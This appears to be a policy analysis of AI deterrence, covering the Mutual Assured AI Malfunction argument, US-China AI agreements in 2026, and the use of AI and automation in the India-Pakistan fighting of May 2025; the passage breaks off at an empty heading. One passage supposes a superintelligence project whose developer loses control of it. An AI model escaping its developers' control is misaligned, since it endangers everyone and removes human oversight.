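# Regional rivalries and AI deterrence between the United States and China

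## AI deterrence between the great powers and the states it leaves out

AI deterrence is the effort to stop a rival state from building or using artificial intelligence in dangerous ways by threatening to punish the attempt or make it futile. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, the two great powers that lead in the technology. But many of the world's armed disputes are between other states, such as India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and North and South Korea. China also has a regional rivalry of its own, through its border dispute with India. The armed forces of all these states are adopting AI. Restraint between Washington and Beijing might calm the regional rivalries, make no difference to them, or shift the AI competition to the regional states.

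A state deters another by convincing it that an action would do it more harm than good. The textbook case is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had good reason to strike first. According to the stability–instability paradox, this kind of deterrence can leave enemies freer to fight limited wars. Political scientists call a pair of states whose main military concern is each other a dyad. Outside states usually get involved in a dyad, often as patrons. A patron is a stronger state that supplies a client state with arms, technology or protection, and can also withhold them. For example, China arms Pakistan, and the United States protects South Korea.

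Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models with very large amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Running a finished model takes far less compute. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, so a government that could never train a frontier model may still use a good one. A state can therefore compete heavily in the military uses of AI, such as software that sorts drone footage or proposes targets, without being one of the few that compete to train frontier models.

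### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a much-debated case for AI deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state holds back from seeking AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt.

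Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if only one state had it, that state could speed up every branch of weapons research at once. The state might learn to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to block a retaliatory strike. They call this outcome a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state overpowers its enemies with drones or cyberweapons but leaves nuclear deterrence intact.

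*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a lead of a few months could turn into a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. Suppose one system does world-class research at 100 times human speed and its owner makes 10,000 copies. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. The argument holds even with a much smaller gain, since a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

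Rivals have reason for alarm however a superintelligence project turns out. They are at the developer's mercy if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone, including the developer, is in danger if it loses control. A rival government can therefore decide that it wants the project stopped without working out which outcome is more likely.

A rival state has several ways to act against an AI project, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. In order of escalation, they are spying, covert sabotage of a training run by insiders or hackers, open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, physical strikes on the building, and hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Attacks on data centres in Iran and the Gulf in 2026 have since made physical strikes easier to imagine. Burying the chips underground would offer poor protection because insiders and hackers could still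 get in. Construction would also take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost would run to several hundred billion dollars.

Under the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that expects sabotage will not bid for AI dominance, and one capable rival that fears such a bid is enough to bring the sabotage on, so no treaty is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but they want governments to maintain it deliberately by spelling out which acts would bring which response, placing large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

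MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND object that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on regardless, but answer that the threat would still force a determined state to spend heavily on protection, and could steer it away from the riskiest methods. This fallback claim is much more modest than the original, which was that MAIM would prevent bids for dominance, not just make them slower and more expensive.

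### Superpowers, pariahs and everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that threats can influence the intentions of superpowers, because superpowers can calculate. They consider "rogue actors", defined as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", less predictable and propose limiting their capabilities instead. They therefore want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that chips are where their owners declared them, and the chips could report their location and shut down if moved to an unauthorised country. The weights of dangerous models also need guarding, because nobody can recall them after a public release.

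This leaves a large gap between the superpowers and the small pariah states, and India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all fall into it. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a "multipolar regime with responsible states" over either a monopoly or open access for all, which presumably gives some of these countries a place. It is harder to say how a state qualifies as responsible when its neighbour regards it as a mortal threat, and their chapters on deterrence and nonproliferation do not discuss any pair of regional rivals. Iran and North Korea, which each belong to such a pair, appear as illustrations, Iran as the target of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its nuclear facilities, and North Korea as a state that has stolen billions through hacking.

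They come closest to the subject in a passage on drones, where they warn that large numbers of autonomous drones could draw states into an unintended clash by approaching disputed lines or misreading ambiguous signals. They recommend crisis hotlines, routine exchanges and other confidence-building measures, which are limited agreements meant to prevent war by misunderstanding. More than one Asian border is disputed and has drones on both sides. But the passage concerns military uses of AI and does not discuss the threat of sabotage.

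Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. A nuclear-armed state that sees a hostile neighbour pulling ahead in AI could reason the same way. But the neighbour's lead would have to look decisive, and it probably wouldn't unless the neighbour was at the frontier of AI.

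### Poor observation and unclear red lines

Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know roughly what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold disputes that this is feasible in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips, compute and data centres, but these are unreliable guides to progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it far more cheaply than comparable American models, senior American officials said they were surprised. This was partly due to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and it is spread over many laboratories. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent sent to check a rival's progress can steal its research.

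A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. It might also miss a real superintelligence project. Arnold worries more that once both sides know such mistakes are possible, each will have reason to fear a mistaken attack and therefore to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of the diagnosis. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but argue that the race for superintelligence creates that risk with or without MAIM, and that inspection and agreed procedures would reduce it. This is a reasonable defence of their recommendations, but it is weaker support for the claim that MAIM is already the default, because the inspections meant to stabilise the regime do not yet exist. Smaller states, with smaller intelligence services, would presumably see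 even less of their rivals' AI progress.

The other objection is that MAIM has no clear red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation by itself. They argue that a rival would be justified in disrupting it. The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines with more margin.

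They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying where the limit lies, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This suggests that vague thresholds can deter, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everyone would also recognise taking down the grid as an attack, while training a model looks like ordinary business until quite late. With AI, a vague threshold and a poor view of the other side's activity therefore make each other worse.

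### American and Chinese restraint in December 2026

The existing restraint between the two governments looks little like MAIM. It consists of real American limits on chip exports and a set of mostly weak bilateral commitments.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The protocol falls under the nonproliferation half of the programme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the two governments' interests overlap most. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China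 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the September meeting produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. President Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). Bessent was more hopeful on 10 November, expecting the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

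Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways that are not equivalent. In one version, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would leave room for smaller strikes by autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The pledge also covers only the two countries' own forces, so it puts no obligation on Pakistan's army or Israel's.

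Chip controls have more effect. Bessent said in the same interview that the best AI chip Chinese buyers can obtain under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits further, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States is using these controls to hold back China, and they do not slow American developers. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

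None of these measures caps the size or capability of the models either country may train. The testing exchanges and the military memorandum were still plans when the two governments announced them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Three possible answers for the regional rivals

If restraint between the great powers becomes firmer, they may also restrain their clients. The United States and China control much of what a regional power would need for advanced AI, from chips and cloud services to the weapons that use them, and they could make supply depend on good behaviour. They have already taken the same position on a regional state's weapons. In September, as Wu reported, both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear arms. But a patron may value its client's strength more than its client's restraint, especially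 if the patron can no longer compete as freely at the frontier. Evidence that patrons do restrain their clients would be a case in which a patron withheld AI technology, or threatened to, and the client changed course.

Alternatively, the rivals may race each other. They would not need to aim for superintelligence, since an advantage over the neighbour might justify the expense. MAIM would then reappear on a smaller scale, with each side tempted to sabotage the other's data centres and neither able to see much of what is inside them. Likely signs of such a race would be governments citing the enemy next door to defend national training programmes, and attacks on compute intended to stop a model. An attack that merely adds to the damage of a war already under way would be weak evidence of one.

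Regional rivals might simply adopt AI that others have made, and this may well be the more common case. They could buy military systems from patrons and download open-weight models, which leading Chinese firms increasingly offer, as AI Frontiers noted. Neither rival would then come near a threshold that alarms Washington or Beijing, so their rivalry would not disturb restraint at the frontier. That restraint would not affect their rivalry either, because a ban on training more powerful models would not remove those the Indian and Pakistani armed forces already had. Even a model well behind the frontier may be good enough to pick out a radar station.

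## India and Pakistan: the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025 in their most serious clash in decades. Indian officers later said they had used AI heavily in the operation, which would make this one of the first wars between regional rivals in which AI played a significant part. The extent of AI's role is hard to establish because both governments made claims that outsiders could not check.

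### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers singled out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. Its armed forces began planning a strike that day, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a summary of a study by the Centre d'Histoire et de Prospective Militaires (CHPM), a Swiss institute for military history.

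India struck nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May and named the campaign Operation Sindoor. The Indian Army appears to have used guided artillery and drones to hit the seven sites close to Indian-administered Kashmir, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary. The air force attacked the other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur in Pakistani Punjab, with cruise missiles and other long-range weapons. India had not attacked that deep in Punjab since the 1971 war.

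Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children. India said they killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. The Indian figure is doubtful, since Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly been clearing people out of likely targets. India avoided Pakistani military sites that night to signal restraint, which left Pakistan's air defences intact.

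### The air battle

Layton's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* puts the number of fighters in the air at 72 Indian and 42 Pakistani. The CHPM's figures agree with the Indian number. According to The Week's *Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor* (2026), Pakistani ground radars and an Erieye long-range radar aircraft detected 60 Indian planes in eight groups, including 14 French-built Rafales, and about a dozen more joined later. No crewed aircraft from either side is known to have crossed the border during the four days.

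Pakistan did better in this battle than at any later point. Its air force had combined data from radar planes, ground radars and electronic listening equipment into one picture of the sky. A Pakistani J-10C fighter apparently hit an Indian Rafale with a Chinese PL-15 missile from about 180 kilometres away. A radar plane reportedly supplied the targeting data, so the Rafale's pilot did not know of the attack until less than a minute before impact. Layton blames an intelligence failure, since India had underestimated the missile's range. India kept its crewed aircraft out of action for the next two days.

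Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian jets. Indian officials at first neither confirmed nor denied any loss. Layton counts two, perhaps three, while the Stimson Center found supporting evidence for up to four, including photographs of wreckage from a Rafale and a Mirage 2000. In January 2026, the CHPM listed a Rafale, a Mirage 2000 and one Russian-built fighter as lost. Three is therefore a reasonable estimate, and there is little evidence for six.

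### The drone exchanges

On the night of 7 May Pakistan sent drones and missiles towards fifteen places in northern and western India, according to the PIB, the Indian government's press office. Pakistani spokesmen denied attacking with drones until the final night, although videos and witness accounts show that Indian gunners were firing at something. Indian newspapers later reported that most of the drones were crude. Pakistan probably sent them to clutter radar screens and make Indian air defences reveal their positions.

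Indian officials reported 300 to 400 drones in the largest wave and about 600 over the whole conflict, while the CHPM's total is more than a thousand. Nobody has published a list of debris that would show which count is right.

India replied on the morning of 8 May with Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli-made weapons that circle over an area, find a radar by its signals and dive into it. India said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 25 drones that day and 77 by the following afternoon, but admitted that one attack had wounded four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. India attacked four more air-defence sites the next night and said it had knocked out another radar, and each radar lost left Pakistan more exposed to a larger air attack.

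### The air bases and the ceasefire

Late on 9 May Pakistan moved to heavier weapons. It launched Yiha-III attack drones, developed with Turkey, and Fatah-I rockets with a range of 140 kilometres. It also fired a longer-range Fatah-II towards Delhi, which India intercepted over the town of Sirsa shortly after midnight.

About two hours later India attacked eleven Pakistani military sites, most of them air bases. It used decoys and anti-radar drones to occupy the defences, then fired about 15 BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles and other missiles from inside Indian airspace. One target was Nur Khan, an air base next to Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. A second wave followed at 10 in the morning, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*, again drawing on the CHPM.

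Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate", BusinessWorld reported. Indian commanders said they had struck because of Pakistan's drones. The Stimson Center observes that by that stage neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate.

Satellite images confirm Indian hits at most of the air bases, but the extent of the damage is less clear. The CHPM concluded that the strikes put Sargodha, a major fighter base, out of operation, but Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute judged that none of the damaged bases had been disabled. Images from 11 May show repairs at Sargodha. Pakistan claimed "major damages" at 15 Indian bases. India admitted limited damage at four, and the available images show nothing worse. Layton and the CHPM conclude that India had gained the advantage in the air by 10 May.

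The two armies' directors of military operations agreed to a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon, after American mediation. Fewer than 200 people had died on both sides. More than 50 of them died along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The armies fought there mostly with rifles, mortars and artillery, and these older weapons may have killed more people than all the missiles and drones.

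### How Akashteer works

Hundreds of small drones are hard to defend against because each gun crew sees only the patch of sky its own radar covers. Two crews may fire at the same drone while another passes between them. Akashteer, a command system carried on army vehicles and built by state-owned Bharat Electronics, is meant to solve this problem.

Akashteer receives readings from several kinds of radar, including tactical control radars, a lightweight radar for low-flying targets and the radar of the Akash missile. It works out which readings belong to the same object and combines them into a single track with a position, speed and direction. Rajan (2025), an Indian air force officer, writes in *CUAS and Air Defence Triumph in Operation Sindoor* that Akashteer then classifies each track as a threat or not and allocates a weapon. The weapon is usually the one closest to the target. Ray writes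 in *Indian Army's home-grown Akashteer air defence systems block Pakistan's air adventure* that commanders of front-line units see the same picture as headquarters and can decide for themselves to engage. In May 2025 the army had Akashteer at six points on the western front and had received almost 200 of the 455 units on order.

The system also exchanges data with the air force's command network and the navy's. A missile battery that receives a track from elsewhere can leave its own radar off until the target is within range, which Pakistan seems not to have expected. According to IANS's *Operation Sindoor underscored India's dominant air defence system against Pakistan*, the CHPM found that Indian batteries switched on their radars only for very short periods, and that the shared picture also included reports from cameras and civilian observers. Drones sent to expose the radars' positions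 would have found few of them transmitting.

The Indian government's account overstates the results. PIB's *Akashteer* credits the system with neutralising "every inbound projectile" on the last night, when, according to India's foreign ministry, four bases were damaged. Independent analysts agree that India stopped most of what Pakistan sent, but Akashteer should not get all the credit. By the CHPM's estimate, anti-aircraft guns shot down more than half the drones, and jamming stopped much of the remainder. Rajan notes that the jammers were not yet connected to Akashteer or to the air force's network.

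Sources disagree on whether Akashteer counts as AI. The government calls it automated and does not mention AI. The trade magazine DefStrat says it uses "AI-based fusion algorithms". The state broadcaster DD News reported that it relied on AI-based decisions and used no active radar, a claim that India TV repeated. The radar claim is wrong, since the government lists the radars that feed the system.

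Fusing radar tracks and choosing the nearest gun do not require modern AI. The American SAGE network used computers to combine radar reports in the late 1950s. Akashteer may well use some machine learning, for instance to tell a small drone from a bird, but its makers have not published anything that shows this. On present evidence, it is a good, fairly traditional automated command system.

### What AI did in intelligence and targeting

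The main evidence that AI was used comes from an October 2025 press briefing by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who was in charge of the Indian Army's information systems during the fighting. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he said the army had used about 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. AI tools, including small language models, combined data from different sensors, assessed threats and summarised events from the previous three hours.

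Two of the applications were more closely connected to weapons. One collated electronic intelligence, using a model the army had trained on 26 years of data about Pakistani equipment. The model could recognise a radar by its signal and track where it had moved and which unit it belonged to. The other predicted the weather deep inside Pakistan, because wind pushes long-range shells off course. The army used guided artillery on 7 May, so better forecasts could have affected the first strikes. Sahni did not describe the forecasting tool as choosing targets, and said that humans remained involved in decisions throughout.

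The accuracy figures are poorly supported. Rediff quoted "over 90 per cent" for the tracking of Pakistani sensors, while ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* gave 94 per cent for locating equipment such as guns and missile units. Neither account includes the number of positions checked or how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. They also differ on the weather forecast, which covers 72 hours in one and 48 in the other. Sahni was also describing his own service's software when the army was about to introduce a larger language model. The general picture is believable because these tools can sort large amounts of intelligence, but the army has not identified any target that AI found and its analysts would have missed.

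An article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine linked to the Stimson Center, claims that major cities and military installations were struck "directly using artificial intelligence (AI) targeting". It does not identify a targeting system used in any of the strikes. Its discussion is mostly about the future, and covers India's drone purchases, its plans for AI satellites, and electronic-warfare equipment that is "likely to be upgraded with AI".

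The targets are evidence against the claim. Analysts had associated the sites at Muridke and Bahawalpur with anti-Indian militant groups for decades. Air bases do not move, and their runways are visible in commercial satellite images. A planner can give a cruise missile the coordinates of such fixed sites before launch. The SCALP missile does compare the image from its infrared camera with a stored one in the final seconds of flight, but European air forces have had that technology since the early 2000s, so it was not new in 2025 even if it counts as AI targeting.

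The argument that AI helped India find targets is more convincing for Pakistan's mobile radars, which the Indian army's software was designed to track. The Harpy and Harop attacks of 8 and 9 May depended on knowing roughly where those radars were, and AI could have supplied that information. However, no public source connects the software to a particular attack, and it is unclear whether the army's intelligence tools served the units that launched the drones. It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI helped India look for some military targets. No evidence supports the stronger claim in South Asian Voices.

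DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from India's defence research agency, lists an Economic Times article headed "AI warfare is here", about the Harop and the Heron, a surveillance drone. A Harpy finds its target without a pilot, but it does so by following radio emissions, and Israel was already exporting the weapon in the 1990s. Nobody has shown that Pakistan's drones coordinated as a swarm or used AI to recognise targets, and sending many drones at once requires neither.

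There is even less evidence that Pakistan used AI. Its officers attributed the success of 7 May to their understanding of the electromagnetic environment and their awareness of the battle, and did not credit AI. Pakistan's air force has had an AI centre since 2020 that works on data fusion, among other subjects, so some of the centre's software may have been in use. Rahul Gandhi, the Indian opposition leader, raised concerns in parliament about how closely China and Pakistan had worked together during the fighting. The South Asian Voices article finds no sign that the centre shares operational systems or live data links with China, but this does not rule out less visible help.

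Independent military analysts explain the fighting without AI. Adrien Fontanellaz of the CHPM, in his half of a paper with Naik (*When Strategy Met Geopolitics*, 2026), attributes India's success to layered air defences, loitering munitions used against Pakistani radars and precision strikes on air bases, all under clear political objectives. Layton emphasises missile range and the sharing of radar data. These analysts work mostly from wreckage, satellite images and official statements, so they could have missed software that played a supporting role. But if AI had decided an important engagement, the Indian Army would have had strong reason to mention it in October.

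### Fabricated images and official falsehoods

False reports spread throughout the conflict. Indian television channels falsely announced that Islamabad had fallen and that Karachi had been attacked. Some fabrications used AI. In one deepfake video, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets reported the video as genuine. Other fakes were old footage with new captions.

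One video supposedly showed an Indian strike on Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site near Sargodha, but it dated from 2015 and another conflict. India denied the strike, and in May 2025 the Stimson Center found minimal evidence for it. The CHPM later reported that satellite images confirmed Indian strikes on underground complexes at Murid and near Sargodha, which India had not mentioned. The rumour about Kirana Hills may therefore have been partly true, and the fake video made it easier to dismiss.

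There is no evidence that a fabricated image or video changed a decision by either government. American officials became more worried on 9 May, but CNN's sources attributed this to intelligence the United States had received.

Official falsehoods, which did not require AI, probably did more harm. Because Pakistan denied its drone attack of 7–8 May, the Indian response the next morning looked to the Pakistani public like new aggression. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government had failed to hit back. Then, in the early hours of 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that came down on Indian territory. No evidence for this has appeared. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for launching ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of the coming Indian attack.

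### Faster than in 2019?

The previous crisis began on 14 February 2019, when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan, twelve days later. Pakistan answered with air strikes the following day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. It soon returned him, and the crisis largely ended there.

In 2025 India took fifteen days to respond, so the political decision to use force was slightly slower than before, but the fighting that followed was faster. Pakistani fighters were already in position when India launched its first missiles, and they shot down Indian jets within hours. India answered the first drone attack by the next morning. On 10 May only about two hours separated the interception over Sirsa from the strikes on the air bases.

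Weapons explain most of the difference between the fighting in 2019 and in 2025. In 2019 Indian pilots crossed into Pakistani airspace to bomb Balakot. By 2025 both air forces could hit each other from well inside their own borders, and drones let them keep attacking without risking the capture of another pilot. Several of the most important weapons on both sides had arrived since 2019, including India's Rafales and Pakistan's PL-15 missiles. A BrahMos missile flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 200 kilometres in about four minutes, regardless of the software its operators use.

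Automation sped up air defence. In 2019 an Indian missile crew mistook one of the air force's own helicopters for an enemy and shot it down, killing six airmen aboard. A shared picture of the sky makes that error less likely and lets crews fire sooner at real threats. The army also says AI shortened its "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, but it has not released timings from before and after. Even if the claim is true, faster artillery strikes do not mean that leaders decide more quickly to go to war.

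Sahar Khan, in APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026), argues that AI-assisted targeting and automated air defence could leave commanders only seconds to check a threat, and that operators may trust a machine's mistaken reading. This danger is real for a crew deciding whether to fire, but in May 2025 people were still making the decisions to start each new round of strikes and to stop, and those decisions took hours. According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first rang the hotline at 9:15 a.m. on 10 May and did not speak to his Indian counterpart until 1:15 p.m.

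## India's and Pakistan's military AI, and what China supplies

India's military AI programme involves all three services, state laboratories and many start-ups. Pakistan's programme is smaller, centres on its air force and depends on China, which has supplied roughly four-fifths of Pakistan's imported arms in recent years. Both countries have expanded their plans since May 2025, and writers on each side describe an AI arms race. Any such race concerns military uses of AI, because neither country is close to training a frontier model.

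### India's institutions and money

In February 2018 the Indian government appointed a task force on AI in defence under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the industrial group Tata Sons. A year later, on the task force's advice, it created two bodies, as Joshi recounts in *AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which gives general direction. The Defence AI Project Agency, under the ministry's top official for arms production, is responsible for bringing AI into use.

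India's defence ministry told parliament in August 2022 that state-owned arms companies had finished 40 of 70 planned AI projects. It had also set aside 1 billion rupees a year, then about $13 million, for AI in the armed forces, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). That would equal about one rupee in every 7,800 of the 2026–27 defence budget, which IDSA's *Ministry of Defence 2026–27 Budget Estimates* puts at about 7.85 trillion rupees, 15 per cent more than the year before. India's total spending on military AI must be higher, because the services also pay for AI when they buy drones, radars and command systems.

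In *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, the Pakistani writers Mirza and Mujahid (2025) compare a $1.25 billion Indian government investment in AI, announced in 2024, with $1.67 million for a Pakistani robotics centre with laboratories in 13 universities. But the Indian figure matches the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, a largely civilian programme that subsidises chips for companies and researchers. India certainly spends more than Pakistan, but neither figure measures a military programme.

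Much of the new equipment comes from small companies. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, the civil servant Ranjan (2026) writes that the defence ministry's start-up scheme, Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), has signed about 650 contracts, and that a related fund offers up to 250 million rupees per start-up. These contracts cover defence technology in general, so only some involve AI. One Bengaluru start-up, NewSpace Research, helped develop the army's first offensive drone swarm, which arrived in February 2023 and can reportedly hit targets 50 kilometres inside enemy territory. The air force has ordered 200 swarm-attack drones from another company, Veda Aeronautics.

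India also plans 52 surveillance satellites with AI features over five years, according to South Asian Voices. A larger fleet would pass over the same place more often, and software could compare successive images to detect a radar or missile launcher that had moved. Most of this is still planned, but according to Mirza and Mujahid, India has already placed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China.

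Indian analysts are less impressed by the programme than Pakistani ones. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, complains that the defence and intelligence organisations all develop AI separately, and that processors take so long to arrive that they are out of date on delivery. Joshi points out that a model cannot check army data against naval or air force data if the services do not share them. More money would not necessarily fix this. Mukherjee (2026), in *A Halting Turn*, argues more generally that military bureaucracies set in their habits can only change so far, even with good intentions.

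### Language models for the Indian forces

The Indian Army said in October 2025 that it would have a military language model working within six months, as Kumar reported in *AI widely used in Op Sindoor* (2025). In February 2026 it set up an AI laboratory with CoRover, the company behind the BharatGPT model, according to the financial website NiftyTrader (2026).

A larger agreement followed with Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that released its main model, Sarvam-105B, early in 2026. In March Sarvam launched a division, Chanakya, to install its models on networks with no internet connection. In April Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) relayed a report that Sarvam and other firms were discussing a defence AI centre worth 3 billion rupees with the ministry. At that point Chanakya had not disclosed any signed defence contract.

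On 27 October Sarvam announced a memorandum with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the joint staff of the three services, to build software for operations, training and decision support. The memorandum runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists "target acquisition" among the areas of focus, along with combining data along the chain from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it. Humans are to retain oversight of operational decisions. All three services would use the same models, which could reduce the duplication that Gowri describes.

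The memorandum is a framework for future projects and does not show that any Indian unit is using a Sarvam model in operations. Language models may not be what the forces need most. Business Today reported that the main requirement for the proposed centre was processing sensor data on an industrial scale, which is largely a different kind of AI. Sarvam-105B is open-weight, so the Pakistani army could download it too. Any Indian advantage would have to come from Indian military data and from connecting the model to Indian sensors and command systems.

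### Pakistan's AI centre, exercises and new commands

Pakistan's best-known military AI body is the air force's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC). The air chief opened it in August 2020 for civil and military research, according to Dawn's *PAF opens artificial intelligence and computing centre* (2020). It researches threat recognition, ways to combine sensor data, and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software learns to identify and counter unfamiliar signals, among other subjects. The centre has since grown under the air force's technology park, where it works with universities and companies, according to Second to None's *CENTAIC's Transformation Under PAF NASTP* (2024). The article's heavy praise makes it hard to tell what the centre has built. The army set up its own Centre for Emerging Technologies within its Cyber Command in 2022.

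In February 2026 Pakistan's air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle in the south of the country. It used two opposing forces and focused on "AI-enabled, net-centric operations", according to Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026). Dawn's *PAF successfully completes 'Golden Eagle' training exercise* reports that a new command centre at air headquarters in Islamabad ran the whole exercise. Arab Times' *Pakistan Air Force successfully conducts tech-centric training exercise* (2026) adds that crewed and uncrewed aircraft operated together.

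These reports all repeat a statement by the military's press office, which describes the AI only in general terms. The exercise shows what the air force wants to be able to do, but because it was held at home, it can't establish whether the software would work against Indian jamming.

Later that month the air chief, Zaheer Ahmed Baber Sidhu, said the air force had created a "home-grown multi-domain Kill Chain", ARY News reported in *PAF establishes unique home-grown multi-domain 'Kill Chain'* (2026). Pakistan has good reason to write such software itself, because its fighters are mostly Chinese, American or jointly built with China, its Erieye radar aircraft are Swedish, and no foreign supplier has much interest in making them all work together. Sidhu acknowledged in the same speech that money is a constraint, according to The News' *'Swift Retort' anniversary* (2026).

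Pakistan's main new formation since the fighting is the Army Rocket Force Command, which Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced in August 2025 to operate conventional missiles. A constitutional amendment that November created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, who is responsible for nuclear forces. A rocket force needs to find targets hundreds of kilometres away and strike them before they move. AI could speed up this work, though neither command is an AI organisation.

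### Chinese deliveries and offers

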